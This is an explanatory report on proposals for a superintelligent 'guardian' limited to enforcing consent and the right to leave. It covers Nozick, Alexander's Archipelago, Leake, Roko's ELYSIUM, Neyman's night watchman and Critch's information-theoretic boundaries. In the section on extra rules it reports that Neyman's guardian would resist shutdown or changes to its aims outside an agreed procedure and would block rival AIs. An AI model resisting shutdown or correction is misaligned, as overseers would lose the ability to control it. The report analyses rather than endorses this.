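# Superintelligence That Enforces Only Consent and the Right to Leave

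## What it means to enforce only non-interference

A superintelligence is an artificial intelligence that exceeds human ability in every intellectual task. Some proposals would limit it to stopping people and groups from interfering with one another without consent, and keeping it possible for everyone to leave the community they live in. It would leave goals such as ending poverty, curing disease and improving people's character to the people living under it.

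This report usually calls such a system a "guardian". It differs from a police force or a peacekeeping mission in that no one can defy it. The philosopher Robert Nozick noted in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that an ordinary state claims the sole right to decide who may use force, yet groups such as the Mafia go on using force inside its borders. A guardian would leave no group able to do this. In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), Eric Neyman (2025) gives the example of Russia preparing to invade Poland. The system would tell the Russian government that the invasion would fail. A rational government would then back down, but if it did not, the system would destroy its weapons without injuring people. To keep its power, the system must also stop anyone from building a rival it could not control, so in Neyman's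 proposal it would inspect or prevent the training of other superintelligences.

The guardian's mandate covers only certain acts between parties. The makers of a system this strong could instead describe the outcomes they want, such as long and happy lives, and leave the system to bring them about. Under that mandate, a death from cancer would be as much a failure as a death from a stabbing. In a remark that *Safety first* quotes, the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, expects a system that guards boundaries to prevent deaths from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer. A cancer grows inside the body, and the system would have to cross the patient's own boundary to reach it. Davidad accepts this limit. For him the central problem is getting through a dangerous period without creating a worse danger, and in a passage that *Boundaries for formalizing a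 bare bones morality* reproduces, he sets aside the question of aligning an AI with "all that is good and beautiful".

### The rule and its terms

In its simplest form the rule has two clauses. No one may interfere with a person or community without consent, and anyone may leave.

A boundary is the line around a person or community that others may not cross without consent. In *«Boundaries», Part 1*, Critch (2022) gives the examples of a cell membrane, a person's skin, a family's fence, a network firewall and a national border. He means a layer that physically or cognitively separates a living system from its surroundings, not just any social convention.

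Suppose Ana and Ben are neighbours, and the boundary is Ana's locked front door. A crossing is any influence that passes the boundary, such as Ben's knock or the smell of his cooking. A violation is a crossing that the rule forbids, such as Ben picking the lock. Interference is an act by one party that affects another in a way the rule counts as needing consent. If Ana invites Ben to dinner, he violates nothing by coming in, but he commits a violation if he stays after she asks him to leave. Her permission removes the wrong only when it is valid, meaning that she gives it with enough knowledge, freedom and competence. If Ben got her to invite him in by posing as a gas inspector, the invitation would not count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* illustrates the same power of consent with a boxing match, in which each fighter waives the right not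 to be punched in the nose by agreeing to the bout.

Exit has a weaker and a stronger form. Suppose Ana belongs to a strict religious settlement. She has formal exit if no one may stop her from leaving. She has effective exit if she also knows of other places to live, can afford to leave and has somewhere to go.

Bargaining theory helps to explain why the two clauses belong together. The deal two parties reach depends on their disagreement point, the pair of utilities (d₁, d₂) they get if the talks fail. John Nash's solution, for example, selects the feasible pair (u₁, u₂), with neither party below its fallback, that maximises the product (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂). Someone with a poor fallback can therefore expect a poor deal. Critch points out that the theory treats the disagreement point as constant, while in real negotiations one side can often threaten the other's fallback. The disagreement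 point stays constant only if something protects it, and for many people that protection is a home they can go back to. A guardian that kept intruders out and let people leave would protect everyone's disagreement point.

### The night watchman, and rights as limits

Political philosophers discussed something similar to the guardian, but weaker, long before anyone proposed to build one. The night-watchman state of classical liberal theory protects all its citizens against violence, theft and fraud, enforces their contracts, and does little else. It does not redistribute income for the sake of equality, make people moral, or protect them from themselves. Nozick wrote the best-known modern defence of this idea, and Neyman named his proposal after the night-watchman state.

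Nozick also explains what kind of thing a right is, using the example of an "ultraminimal" state, which monopolises force but protects only the people who buy its protection. Its defender seems inconsistent, because he believes that protecting rights is the one thing a state may do, yet he leaves some people's rights unprotected. Nozick replies that this is inconsistent only if the defender treats the non-violation of rights as a goal to achieve as fully as possible. He may instead treat rights as side constraints, which are limits on what anyone may do in pursuit of any goal.

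Treating rights as a goal is easy to confuse with treating them as a constraint, because both give rights great weight. In the goal version, which Nozick calls a "utilitarianism of rights", the agent adds up the violations that would follow from each available act, weighted by seriousness and regardless of who commits them, and picks the act with the lowest total. In the constraint version, the agent first rules out every act that would itself violate someone's rights, then chooses among the rest.

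Suppose a mob has seized five people and will kill them unless the guardian executes a sixth man, whom the mob wrongly blames for a crime, and the guardian has no other way to save the five. If each killing counts as one violation, executing the man leads to one violation and refusing leads to five. A guardian that aims to minimise violations would kill the innocent man, while one bound by side constraints would refuse, even though the five would die. Nozick uses a similar case, in which an official punishes a man he knows to be innocent to calm a rampage.

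Nozick's reason for preferring the second guardian is that people lead separate lives. A person who endures the dentist now to avoid worse pain later benefits from what she endures, while the executed man suffers only for the benefit of others. Nozick argues that society is not a larger being that loses a part and gains on balance, so the execution uses one individual for the sake of others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds this too quick, since a utilitarian need not believe in any social being. She can hold that reducing total harm is rational whoever suffers it, and that the dentist's patient is simply the case with one person in it. To resist her, Nozick needs the further claim that benefits can offset harms only within a single life. He must also get from "no one is obliged to bear this sacrifice" to "whoever imposes it does wrong", and the encyclopedia judges his material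 for that step suggestive but not compelling. A 2011 chapter, *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism*, makes a related complaint, that Nozick slides from "to some extent" to "entirely".

The complaint is stronger when more people are at risk. Nozick says in a footnote that he hopes largely to avoid the question of whether constraints give way before "catastrophic moral horror". The makers of a guardian can't leave that question open as a philosopher can, because whatever they build will do something when the mob holds five million people.

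Designers also can't engineer their way out of choosing between a constraint and a goal. Nozick notes that one can write a constraint as a goal by giving infinite negative weight to one's own violations, but he dismisses this as gimmicky. It also fails in a machine that weighs uncertain outcomes. Nearly every act carries some small chance of a violation, and even a small chance of an infinite loss makes the expected loss infinite, so the guardian would have no acceptable action.

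A ban on aggression can allow force against an aggressor, but it leaves unclear whether force is allowed against innocent people who endanger others or shield an attacker. Nozick describes a man whom someone else has thrown down a well and who will crush the person at the bottom, and captives strapped to the front of an attacker's tanks. He doesn't resolve these cases, but concedes that any view centered on non-aggression must eventually do so.

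An all-powerful guardian could probably disarm almost any mob it met, but the same trade-off arises much more often in surveillance. Christine Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, estimate that preventing attacks with engineered organisms would take about as much monitoring as a pervasive surveillance state carries out. To find one dangerous laboratory, the guardian would have to look into all of them, and perhaps into private homes, making many small uninvited crossings to prevent a few terrible ones. Neyman wants the watching to be minimally intrusive. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann favour a network of automatic agents that reveals nothing to any human unless it detects a danger on a list agreed beforehand. Both ideas reduce the intrusion, but a guardian under side constraints would still need to know whether a search is a violation if no human ever reads the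 results. If it is, the guardian could not carry it out, however many plagues it would prevent.

### What supporters claim for the rule

Supporters of the rule make three claims for it, the most technical being that it is easier to specify than human values. In a January 2023 comment reprinted in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, davidad named "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings" as his favourite aim for an AI and called it "nowhere near as ambitious or idiosyncratic" as human values. "Defend" could describe either a goal or a constraint, so the phrase leaves open what the AI should do about the mob. Peterson and colleagues argue from economics that civilisation already grows mostly through voluntary dealings, which carry people's own preferences into the result. They doubt that any utility function a designer wrote would clearly serve human happiness better,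 and propose that a decentralised system of mutual watchers enforce what they call "rules of voluntarism".

Even a one-sentence rule may need a lot of clarification, though. A reader commenting on Neyman's essay observes that "initiating violence" sounds clear until someone has to apply it. It is unclear, for example, whether trespass or squatting counts as violence, or whether it would be violence for the Chinese government to send police officers to Taiwan to make arrests. *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* expresses a deeper doubt that any finite list of prohibitions could ensure humanity's safety.

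Supporters also expect rival groups to accept the rule even though they would never accept one another's ideals. Neyman imagines the system as the central part of a treaty between the United States and China that averts a race to superintelligence. He compares the bargaining to the drafting of the US Constitution, when the states disagreed about representation and the slave trade but still preferred a compromise to no union. He allows that the treaty might have to include an exception for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which he would regret. With such an exception, the rule would no longer protect everyone from interference. One commenter on his proposal doubts that any major power would give up invasion as a last resort. Another notes that war is currently the fallback when diplomacy fails, so if war were banned, the powers would have to agree on a new disagreement point (the outcome if they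 fail to reach a deal) before they signed. Existing property without war might serve as that outcome on Earth, but there is no obvious equivalent for unclaimed resources in space.

The remaining claim is that the rule leaves the future open. Neyman's system would keep the peace while people grew wiser and made the large decisions later, whereas a system told to produce the best world would build whatever its makers thought best when they switched it on. Robert Wiblin, summarising the philosopher William MacAskill's ideas, describes a similar aim called "viatopia", a good way station from which society can steer itself. The reason for stopping there is that philosophers' utopias have tended to look dystopian before long. Nozick had a similar hope, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick*, that the minimal state could be a framework for a constellation of communities.

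One commenter on Neyman's essay objects that a worldwide monopoly on violence is alarmingly close to global authoritarianism. A monopoly that no one can defy is also hard to reverse. Neyman would therefore let the major powers amend or retire the system by consensus. This keeps the future open only as long as the procedure works, and it gives each of those powers a veto over change, so the claim is more convincing for a temporary guardian than for a permanent one.

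All three claims depend on the definitions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that aggression itself seems to need explaining in terms of rights specified beforehand, as the example of Ana's front door shows. The smell of Ben's cooking crosses her boundary and so does his lockpick, but the idea of a crossing doesn't explain why the lockpick is a violation and the smell is a nuisance she must tolerate. If Ben claims that the house is his and Ana is the intruder, the guardian has to know who owns it before it can tell which of them to stop. Someone has to supply these answers, and a person who values quiet or privacy may answer differently from one who values company or trade. Perhaps the answers lie in facts about where one living thing ends and another begins, which people with opposed ideals could all accept. If they don't, the makers of a guardian are still choosing among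 values when they write the definitions, where the people living under the rule are less likely to notice the choice.

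## The rule sets that have been proposed

Five designs show how a world under such a rule might run. In the two plural-community designs, many self-governing communities live under one authority that keeps the peace among them and protects the right to leave. In the two individual-world designs, each person has a separate domain to shape, and a superintelligent guardian polices contact between domains. The fifth design mainly protects states from one another. The plural-community designs come from writers who had in mind a minimal state and a world government, not a superintelligence. But each of these authorities is meant to be stronger than any community under it, so a guardian could take over most of the same rules.

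### Communities that people can found, join and leave

In the last chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick introduces his framework for utopia with a thought experiment. You can imagine any world and live in it, but every rational being you put there can also imagine another world and move to it. Suppose Ben imagines a kingdom where everyone serves him. His subjects can imagine the same kingdom without Ben, and they move there. Nozick calls a world an association if everyone in it is free to leave in this way, and an "east-berlin" if some of its inhabitants are not. An association is stable if none of its members can imagine another stable association that she would rather join.

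Stability limits what anyone can take from the others. In a simplified version of the argument, let v(A) be the total benefit that the members of association A produce and divide among themselves. Let v(A − i) be the total the others could produce without member i, and let xᵢ be her share. While she stays, the others have v(A) − xᵢ to divide. If xᵢ is greater than v(A) − v(A − i), this is less than v(A − i), so they would do better without her. A member can therefore get at most what her presence adds. Other associations that would gain from her joining compete for her, which pushes her share up towards that limit, much as competition between employers pushes up wages. A person who needs more care than she can repay can expect little under this argument, unless the others want her company or want to help her.

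People in the real world can't imagine their neighbours into existence, so Nozick's practical version lets them found communities, recruit members and leave. A community may abolish private property, enforce a religion or protect its members from their own bad habits, although a minimal state may not impose any of these on everyone. Nozick gives a long list of people, including Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Yogi Berra and Moses, and asks whether one kind of life could be best for them all. A central authority stops communities from seizing one another's people and property, and settles disputes they can't settle themselves. He doesn't specify the form of this authority, and would rather leave room to improve it than fix it permanently.

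Nozick also notes that real communities, unlike imaginary ones, get in one another's way, and that moving between them costs money and finding out about them takes effort. Some communities may keep their members ignorant of the alternatives so that they won't leave. He sees that someone must protect freedom of movement against this, but he doesn't work out how. Alexander's design is largely an attempt to solve this problem.

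### Archipelago

In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), the blogger Scott Alexander reaches a similar arrangement by way of a dispute over which harms a government may act against. Under what he calls the Strict Principle of Harm, it may act only against violence and theft, so it can't restrict a cigarette billboard even if the billboard leads more people to smoke and get cancer. Under the Loose Principle, it may also act against indirect harms, and every faction can describe what it dislikes as an indirect harm. Opponents of gay marriage say it will spread disease, and opponents of religious schools say the pupils will grow up to commit hate crimes. Alexander thinks such arguments never end, so he proposes letting each community choose its own principle.

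In his story, a wizard reveals an unsettled archipelago and gives a ship to any group large enough to start a colony. Conservatives start a community that shows only wholesome films, followers of Ayn Rand start one without business regulation, and people who want to lose weight start one where nobody may leave an open box of doughnuts in the doctors' lounge. Most communities have a charter, which may set up anything from a direct democracy to an absolute monarchy. A united government called UniGov oversees them all and has an army that every community helps to supply.

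UniGov forbids war between communities. It also stops communities from damaging others through pollution, by force if necessary, and from sending them media or goods they have refused. Anyone who wants to leave her community can go to a UniGov embassy and get a free ticket out. If people try to stop her from getting there, or threaten her family, Alexander writes that UniGov "burns their city and salts their field". He is surely exaggerating, but the line raises the question of whom UniGov may punish. A guardian under side constraints couldn't burn the city, because the fire would kill people who had held nobody back, including some who wanted to leave too. UniGov also requires children to learn about the other communities, and it has rules for people who move to escape taxes.

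Alexander expects people with opposed politics to see Archipelago as their own utopia. Libertarians would like how little UniGov does, and conservatives could build close communities around shared values. In another version of the essay, Alexander says that Nozick presented such a world as the culmination of libertarian principles, that the blogger Mencius Moldbug presented it as the culmination of conservative ones, and that he himself reached it from liberal ones. A writer at Survey & Range says the political theorist Chandran Kukathas and the poet Édouard Glissant have also explored the idea. This range of writers gives some support to the claim that rivals could accept a rule of non-interference, but they all found the idea attractive without having to negotiate with anyone over land, taxes or children.

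### A separate world for each person

A community can still oppress a minority of its members, and an individual-world design tries to avoid this by giving each person their own place. Tamsin Leake describes one in a work of fiction, *everything is okay*, and in a companion proposal, ∀V. Elua, an aligned superintelligence (one that reliably pursues the aims its makers intended), secures each person's domain. Leake says the story shows only the part of utopia where she would like to live, so other people's parts could look quite different.

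Leake discusses two limits on this freedom with her readers. People may copy themselves but may not have children, and nobody may enter what she calls a "sufficiently bad hell". People can design their own surroundings and even alter their own minds, but Elua will step in if they suffer too much.

*The ELYSIUM Proposal* (Roko, 2024) would give every human an AI advocate that works out what that person would want after more knowledge and thought, then builds a personal utopia to match. The name stands for "Extrapolated voLitions Yielding Separate Individualized Utopias for Mankind". Baseline rules in every utopia forbid unwanted torture, "even if the torturer enjoys it", and the use of a utopia as a weapon. Roko thinks AIs could help negotiate these rules when the system starts, so humans would not have to write all of them.

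Roko expects separate worlds to need little policing. He points out that most crimes happen between people who live near each other, and that hardly anyone pursues a vendetta against a stranger on another continent. But distance protects people partly by making attacks difficult, and they might not be difficult for a highly intelligent advocate with its own resources. Thomas Cederborg similarly objects that no rules written by people would hold against advocates cleverer than they are. Roko concedes that the systems that carry out people's wishes could conflict with those that prevent attacks, and he has no fully satisfactory way to balance them.

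### Peace between states

Under Neyman's design in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, countries keep their governments, laws and borders. The night watchman stops invasions, genocides and attacks that could kill very large numbers of people, such as the release of an engineered virus. It leaves single murders and other smaller crimes to national police. After writing his proposal, Neyman learned that davidad and the researcher Eric Drexler had considered a very similar idea in 2022, under almost the same name.

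Because the duties are so broad, someone has to decide what they mean in unclear cases. A reader asks what the night watchman would do if a state became brutally oppressive, or began to massacre an ethnic group and the group's region tried to secede. Neyman counts genocide among the catastrophes the night watchman should prevent, but he has no ready answer for the secession. He suggests that a panel could settle such questions, as courts interpret statutes. The system might also simulate a panel and do what its members would have agreed, or work out a fair bargain among the world powers, weighted by each one's power. Under that last method, a small country's protection would depend partly on how strong its neighbours were, which seems wrong for a system whose main job is to protect the weak from invasion.

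Neyman also considers weaker versions. If the United States and China couldn't trust a single system, each might build its own, with the Chinese one overseeing the United States and its allies and the American one overseeing everyone else. The system could use diplomacy instead of force, or it could be split into parts that check one another, with one deciding on an action, another confirming that it is within the system's duties and a third carrying it out. These versions would be harder to abuse. But two guardians can disagree, and a disagreement about Taiwan would bring back the conflict that a guardian was supposed to prevent.

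### How the designs compare

| Design | Who is protected | What counts as a violation | How exit works | Who sets the rules | Is it permanent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick's framework | Individuals and the communities they form | Force, theft and fraud; seizing another community's people or property | Anyone may leave, but at her own cost | Each community for its members; a central authority between communities | The authority stays open to improvement |
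| Alexander's Archipelago | Communities, and members who want to leave | War, harmful pollution, unwanted media, keeping anyone from leaving | Free ticket from an embassy; the capital admits everyone | UniGov for all; each charter for its own community | No end date or procedure for amendment |
| Leake's ∀V and *everything is okay* | Every person, including copies | Entering a domain without consent, having children, extreme suffering | Each person has her own domain, so there is no community to escape | Leake proposes them; Elua enforces them | Leake presents it as a utopia, not a transition |
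| Roko's ELYSIUM | Every human, and to some extent the minds they create | Unwanted torture, using a utopia as a weapon | Humans already live apart | The designers, perhaps after AI-assisted negotiation | The parties settle the rules at the start |
| Neyman's night watchman | States, and humanity as a whole | Invasion, genocide, mass-casualty attacks, building an uncontrolled rival | No right for individuals to leave a country | A treaty among the major powers | No; the major powers can amend or retire it by consensus |

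The rule sets would treat Ana differently if the elders of her settlement locked her up for losing her faith. Nozick's central authority would have to free her, though she might have no money and no idea where to live. UniGov would fly her to a community that wants her, or to the capital if none does. In either individual-world design, she would never have been under the elders' power unless she had chosen to enter a world they shaped. Neyman's night watchman would leave the matter to her national government, and she would stay locked up if that government sided with the elders.

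Ana's case also shows that Neyman's system doesn't follow the two-clause rule, although it is the only one of the five written as a plan for the near future. It bars states from interfering with each other but doesn't give individuals a right to leave. Neyman sees it as a transition, during which countries might agree to form a world government. The night watchman wouldn't stop them as long as nobody forced anyone to join. A reader of his essay would keep such a system for good, on the model of Tim Underwood's novel *The Accord*, in which a permanent night watchman presides over a universe much like Archipelago.

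### The extra rules and the problems behind them

All five authors add something to non-interference and exit, usually because the two clauses leave a problem that no one could ignore in practice.

One such problem is that a guardian can't enforce anything unless it survives. Neyman's guardian would therefore resist any attempt to shut it down or change its aims outside an agreed procedure. The ban on uncontrolled rivals serves the same purpose, but it forbids an act that isn't itself a violation. If Ana trains a powerful AI in her basement, she interferes with nobody, and the guardian would be stopping her because of what her AI might do later. Neyman tries to reduce the burden on everyone else by having the guardian keep improving itself, so that it could safely allow other people stronger AIs as it grew stronger. It might earn the resources for this by trading in the world economy, where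 it would compete with others while also being able to decide which rival AIs they were allowed to build.

Pollution can ruin a community without anyone invading it, so Alexander proposes a rule against harmful spillovers. Every coal fire sends some gas across every border on Earth, and UniGov can hardly forbid them all, so it needs a threshold. Alexander doesn't say how it would choose one. He treats unwanted information similarly, letting each community decide how much to admit. Neyman has no such rule. One of his readers worries that the United States or China might use a superintelligence to disrupt the other's culture, and doubts that a night watchman could easily tell legitimate influence from illegitimate influence.

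Most of Alexander's extra rules are meant to ensure that people can actually leave. A free ticket helps a person who can't afford to go, lessons about the other communities help a child who doesn't know they exist, and the capital takes in adults whom no other community will have. A group with enough support can also get a ship and found a new community. To pay for all this, UniGov collects taxes. Easy exit also creates a problem, since parents can move to a community with high taxes and excellent schools, educate their children there, and return to a low-tax community when it is their turn to pay for other people's children. Communities can refuse some of these families entry, but they can't stop anyone from leaving, so Alexander has UniGov charge such people extra tax after they move.

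He sees that this could be cruel. A lesbian who had fled a conservative Christian community might have to keep paying the people who oppressed her. He suggests that she could pay UniGov instead, purely to discourage abuse, but she would still be paying for having left. UniGov would have to examine why each person moved, or else fine refugees along with tax avoiders. The free ticket makes leaving cheaper and the tax makes it more expensive, and a guardian can't decide how to balance them just by checking whether anyone has interfered with anyone else.

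People who live in separate worlds seldom come into conflict, but they can still come to harm inside those worlds. A reader asks Leake about people who modify their own minds until they are insane and in agony, at which point their consent no longer means much. The reader proposes that each person name a few trusted people, such as a partner, a mother and a best friend, who could restore that person from a backup if they all agreed. Leake worries that they might not agree and the person would go on suffering. She adds that the earlier self in the backup is also a third party, although a very close one.

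Leake would let people try things by default and have Elua restore them if they seemed to be suffering too much. She admits that this won't please everyone. A friend of hers took LSD, had a terrible time for the rest of the day, and is now glad to have tried it, but Leake thinks the friend would have strongly disagreed that day. A rule based on consent has to specify which of the friend's two opinions counts. Leake's limit on suffering avoids that choice by having Elua overrule anyone in a bad enough state, whatever they agreed to beforehand.

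Roko's ban on torture is less of a departure, because it forbids only torture that the victim doesn't want. But one person's utopia may still contain other people. Roko expects most humans to want a world with a status hierarchy and themselves at the top, so someone has to be at the bottom. His rules let an advocate create a mind for that position only if the mind would welcome being created, but this condition raises its own difficulties.

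Roko also has to deal with people who object to what goes on in worlds they'll never visit. He suggests a "cosmic block", which would let a person prevent other utopias from knowing about her, except for certain checks such as whether torture is taking place. He also suggests a veto. If Ben devotes resources to a computation that Ana hates, she can stop it by giving up an equal amount, and the system then destroys both amounts. Since both of them lose, they have a reason to negotiate first. Roko hopes that nobody would then need to attack the whole system to stop one thing inside it.

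In reply, Cederborg shows how a few people could use the veto to kill. Suppose 19 people have equal resources, and ten of them need very little to live on. Those ten can pool their resources, keep a tenth for themselves, and spend the rest on shutting down all the computation that keeps the other nine alive. They give up almost nothing they care about. They could also use credible threats to force one person after another to live as the ten wish. Roko meant the veto to prevent conflict, but without a further rule to protect people's lives, it would allow the killing and coercion that the guardian exists to stop.

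Neyman's remaining rules mostly protect people who have no say today. A government might trade away its descendants' share of the galaxy, or use AI to make a dictatorship permanent, before most of the people who would suffer are born. His guardian would block premature claims to space and other kinds of lock-in, as well as extortion and other underhanded tactics in negotiations. One reader calls these additions poison pills because each one makes rival powers less likely to accept the guardian. The reader argues that most negotiators use some leverage over the other side, and that no major power would give it up.

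No design in the group has only one rule, though Nozick's comes closest. He could treat the right to leave as part of non-interference, since locking Ana in her settlement interferes with her. This works for the formal right to leave, but it can't justify Alexander's tickets, embassies and lessons, because people who have never interfered with Ana would have to pay for them. Nor can it justify Leake's limit on suffering, which may stop a person from doing something to herself that affects nobody else. Even Nozick needs more rules to settle disputes between communities, and he leaves them largely unwritten. The claim that non-interference is easier to specify than human values is therefore most plausible for Nozick's design, which gives the least detail about what the guardian would do.

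### Archipelago as a political model

Alexander himself raises some of the best objections to Archipelago. His communities start on empty islands, but none are left, so people who want to found a new community today must buy land, win independence from a state, or live at sea. He calls Archipelago an interesting exercise and a pure case for comparison, but not a practical solution. A guardian with advanced technology might make room in outer space or in simulated worlds, although somebody would then have to divide up the space or the computers.

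Alexander also doubts that many people would leave. Canada is close to the United States, equally developed and mostly English-speaking, and many Americans prefer its policies, yet very few move there for political reasons. Moving between American states is even easier, but Alexander sees little political migration between them apart from the small Free State Project, whose members move to one state to make it more libertarian. Most people stay because they have homes, jobs, friends and families. He thinks the people who can leave most easily are the very rich and very poor refugees with nothing to lose, and that no country competes hard for the refugees.

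This weakens one of his main arguments for the design. He predicts that oppressive communities would have to treat people better or lose their workers to a nearby communally owned factory. The threat works only if enough workers would leave. Archipelago would make leaving easier than it is now, because its communities would differ more than American states do and the ticket would be free. Even a few departures might worry an employer. But UniGov can't make a person's parents and friends leave with her, and the people with the closest ties to a community may be the ones it can most safely mistreat.

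Others complain that the design makes the wrong people move. If a town persecutes its gay residents, they have to give up their homes while the persecutors keep theirs. Alexander agrees that this is unfair, but replies that if nobody has managed to stop the oppression, a way out is still a large gain. He compares it to a shelter for battered wives, and mentions the Jews who left Eastern Europe and the black Americans who left the South. This is a good reply to someone who has nothing better to offer, but it is less convincing when a guardian could stop the persecution directly and declines to because its rule protects the community's right to govern itself.

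The design also permits segregation. Alexander accepts that white separatists could have their own community, and argues that a black neighbour has little reason to want them next door. He says segregation in the United States was terrible because white governments controlled the money and white people interfered in black communities whenever they wanted something. Archipelago would forbid the interference, and he proposes reparations and redistribution from richer communities to poorer ones to deal with the money. But a night-watchman state doesn't redistribute wealth, and UniGov's main list of duties doesn't include it. He also claims, without offering evidence, that every black person in the segregated South would have taken such a deal. He suggested that Frederick Douglass would probably have joined a separate black community if he could, then added a correction that Douglass might have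 refused or set strict conditions.

Archipelago may also fail to end the arguments about harm that led Alexander to propose it. People who share a charter have less to argue about, but UniGov must still settle disputes between communities, such as how much pollution is too much and whether a radio station near the border counts as broadcasting at the neighbours. It also has to teach every child what Alexander calls a "basic non-brainwashed view of the world", and a strict religious community and a secular one won't agree on what that is. He hopes that people would be proud of UniGov because it lets them stay different from one another. Some surely would be, but Christian parents might not be if UniGov's teacher had just taught their daughter how to leave them.

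Crime is another difficulty, because communities in Archipelago make their own laws and some would be harsh. If UniGov lets a convicted thief leave instead of going to prison, no community can punish anyone who would rather leave. But if UniGov doesn't let convicts leave, a community can hold on to dissidents by making dissent a crime. UniGov would need a list of crimes for which a community may hold a person, and to write that list it would have to judge which of the communities' laws are acceptable.

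A harsher critique, *Why I think Archipelago is the worst post on Slate Star Codex*, targets the essay as both wrong and one of the blog's defining posts. A reader commenting on that critique observes that if California or Texas seceded from the United States, the world would become more like Archipelago, and that the essay implies this would be good. But Archipelago also has an authority that prevents war among its communities and guarantees that people can leave them, and secession would provide neither protection. Moving towards Archipelago one step at a time, as Alexander recommends, is therefore risky when a step creates new borders before anyone has the power to keep them open.

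Alexander suggests safer steps, such as leaving people alone when they form voluntary groups with unusual rules. His example is a conservative Christian law school in Canada that was struggling to get accreditation. He also hopes that society will divide further into subcultures, especially online, where people can choose their company without moving house. *Archipelago politics*, an unfinished page on Meaningness, by contrast treats Archipelago as the natural political form of "subculturalism", the attempt to find meaning in subcultures, and judges that neither can work. An online group is easy to leave, but it can't run a court or a police force, or protect a member who is in trouble with the state she lives in.

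Alexander once ran Archipelago as an online game, in which a world government shielded each small state from the others and held it to the level of technology and magic it had chosen. About two dozen people took part. New states appeared almost every week, among them liberal democracies, monastic orders, socialist communes and a tribe of violent cannibals. After about a year the game began to fade. Two or three of the most active players left at the same time, an older game drew people back, and, as Alexander admits, he had tried to shape the world's history more than some of the others liked. The players were hobbyists who risked nothing and could stop at any time, so the game is very weak evidence about politics. But its founder had granted himself absolute power, and the other players could do little about it except leave, which is the one problem that none of UniGov's rules addresses.

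## Boundaries as a fact about cause and information

Each of the five designs depends on a boundary between one party and another, but none specifies how a machine would find it. Alexander's communities have coastlines, Neyman's states have borders, and in the individual-world designs the guardian builds the walls. A guardian that had to protect Ana wherever she went would need a more general definition. If that definition used only facts about causes and probabilities, the guardian's makers could write it without first agreeing on what is good for her.

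Andrew Critch made the most detailed attempt to define boundaries this way in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022). His definition relies on two technical ideas: that one thing can cause another, and that one thing can carry information about another. It contains no moral terms such as "harm", "right" or "consent".

### Four parts of the world

Critch starts with the complete state of the world at a moment t and assumes that the next state depends only on the present one. He divides the state into four parts that don't overlap and together cover all of it. The viscera, V, are the interior, and the environment, E, is everything beyond the boundary. The boundary itself has an active part, A, which the interior mainly controls, and a passive part, P, which the environment mainly controls. For Ana, V would include her organs and thoughts, A the movements of her hands and mouth, and P the light on her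 retinas and the pressure on her skin.

Some features are hard to classify, such as the position of Ana's hand when Ben shakes it, because both people control it. Critch has suggested sorting such features with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that divides the credit for a joint result among those who contributed to it.

He defines a living system as having four properties. It is a part of the world. It has a boundary that approximately separates its interior from everything else. The active part of the boundary carries influence outward and the passive part carries it inward. The boundary and interior together make decisions that keep all four properties going.

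If the separation were perfect, the environment could change Ana's interior only by first changing P, and she could change the environment only through A. Critch measures how far a real system falls short of this with two quantities, infiltration and exfiltration:

Infil = Aggₜ Mut( (Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁) ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ )

Exfil = Aggₜ Mut( (Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁) ; Vₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ )

Mut(X; Y | Z) is conditional mutual information, the number of bits by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X for someone who already knows Z. Agg combines the results across time steps, for example by taking their average or maximum.

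Suppose an observer knows Ana's interior, actions and perceptions at this moment and wants to predict her interior and actions at the next. Infiltration is how much knowing the current state of her surroundings would improve the prediction. If her surroundings affect her only through her perceptions, infiltration is zero. Exfiltration is how much knowing Ana's current interior would improve a prediction of her next perceptions and surroundings, for an observer who already knows her current perceptions, surroundings and actions.

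When both quantities are zero, A and P form a Markov blanket, which means the inside is statistically independent of the outside given the values of A and P. Critch calls his version an "approximate directed Markov blanket", approximate because real boundaries leak and directed because influence flows out through one part and in through the other.

A guardian that scanned Ana's brain from a distance would raise exfiltration even if no human ever read the results, because the scanner's state would come to depend on her thoughts without any action of hers. But in *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, which explains Critch's idea without most of the mathematics, Chris Lakin defines a boundary violation as infiltration alone and treats exfiltration as a matter of privacy. Under his definition, the scan wouldn't be a violation. The formalism measures infiltration and exfiltration separately,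 and someone still has to decide which of them a guardian should keep low.

### A one-bit example

The smallest useful example has an interior of one bit and an environment of one bit, with A and P held constant. At each step, the environment's bit overwrites the interior's with probability 0.1. Otherwise the interior stays the same. Both bits are fair and independent.

An observer who knows only the present interior bit expects it to change with probability 0.05, because half of all overwrites replace a bit with the same value. That leaves 0.286 bits of uncertainty about the next step. An observer who also knows the environment's bit has no uncertainty when the two bits match. When they differ, the interior bit changes with probability 0.1, which leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty. The average is 0.234 bits. Infiltration is the difference between the two observers' uncertainties, about 0.052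 bits. If the environment overwrote the interior at every step, infiltration would be one full bit.

Let 1 mean that Ana is well and 0 that she is ill. In one world, the environment sometimes contains a medicine, which cures her with probability 0.1 per step if she is ill. In another, it sometimes contains a poison, which makes her ill with probability 0.1 per step if she is well. With fair and independent bits as before, infiltration is about 0.026 bits in both worlds. Mutual information depends only on the probabilities, so swapping the labels "well" and "ill" doesn't change it. A guardian that tried to keep infiltration low would have as much reason to stop the medicine as the poison.

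The measure would also miss a poison that was always there. If the environment never varies, knowing its state can't help anyone predict Ana, so infiltration is zero however ill she becomes. Whoever calculates the measure also has to choose a probability distribution over histories of the world. If it covered only histories in which nothing ever happened to Ana, a line through the middle of her sofa might separate inside from outside as well as her skin does. To rule out such accidental boundaries, the distribution must include histories in which things bump into her, and someone must judge which disturbances are realistic enough to include.

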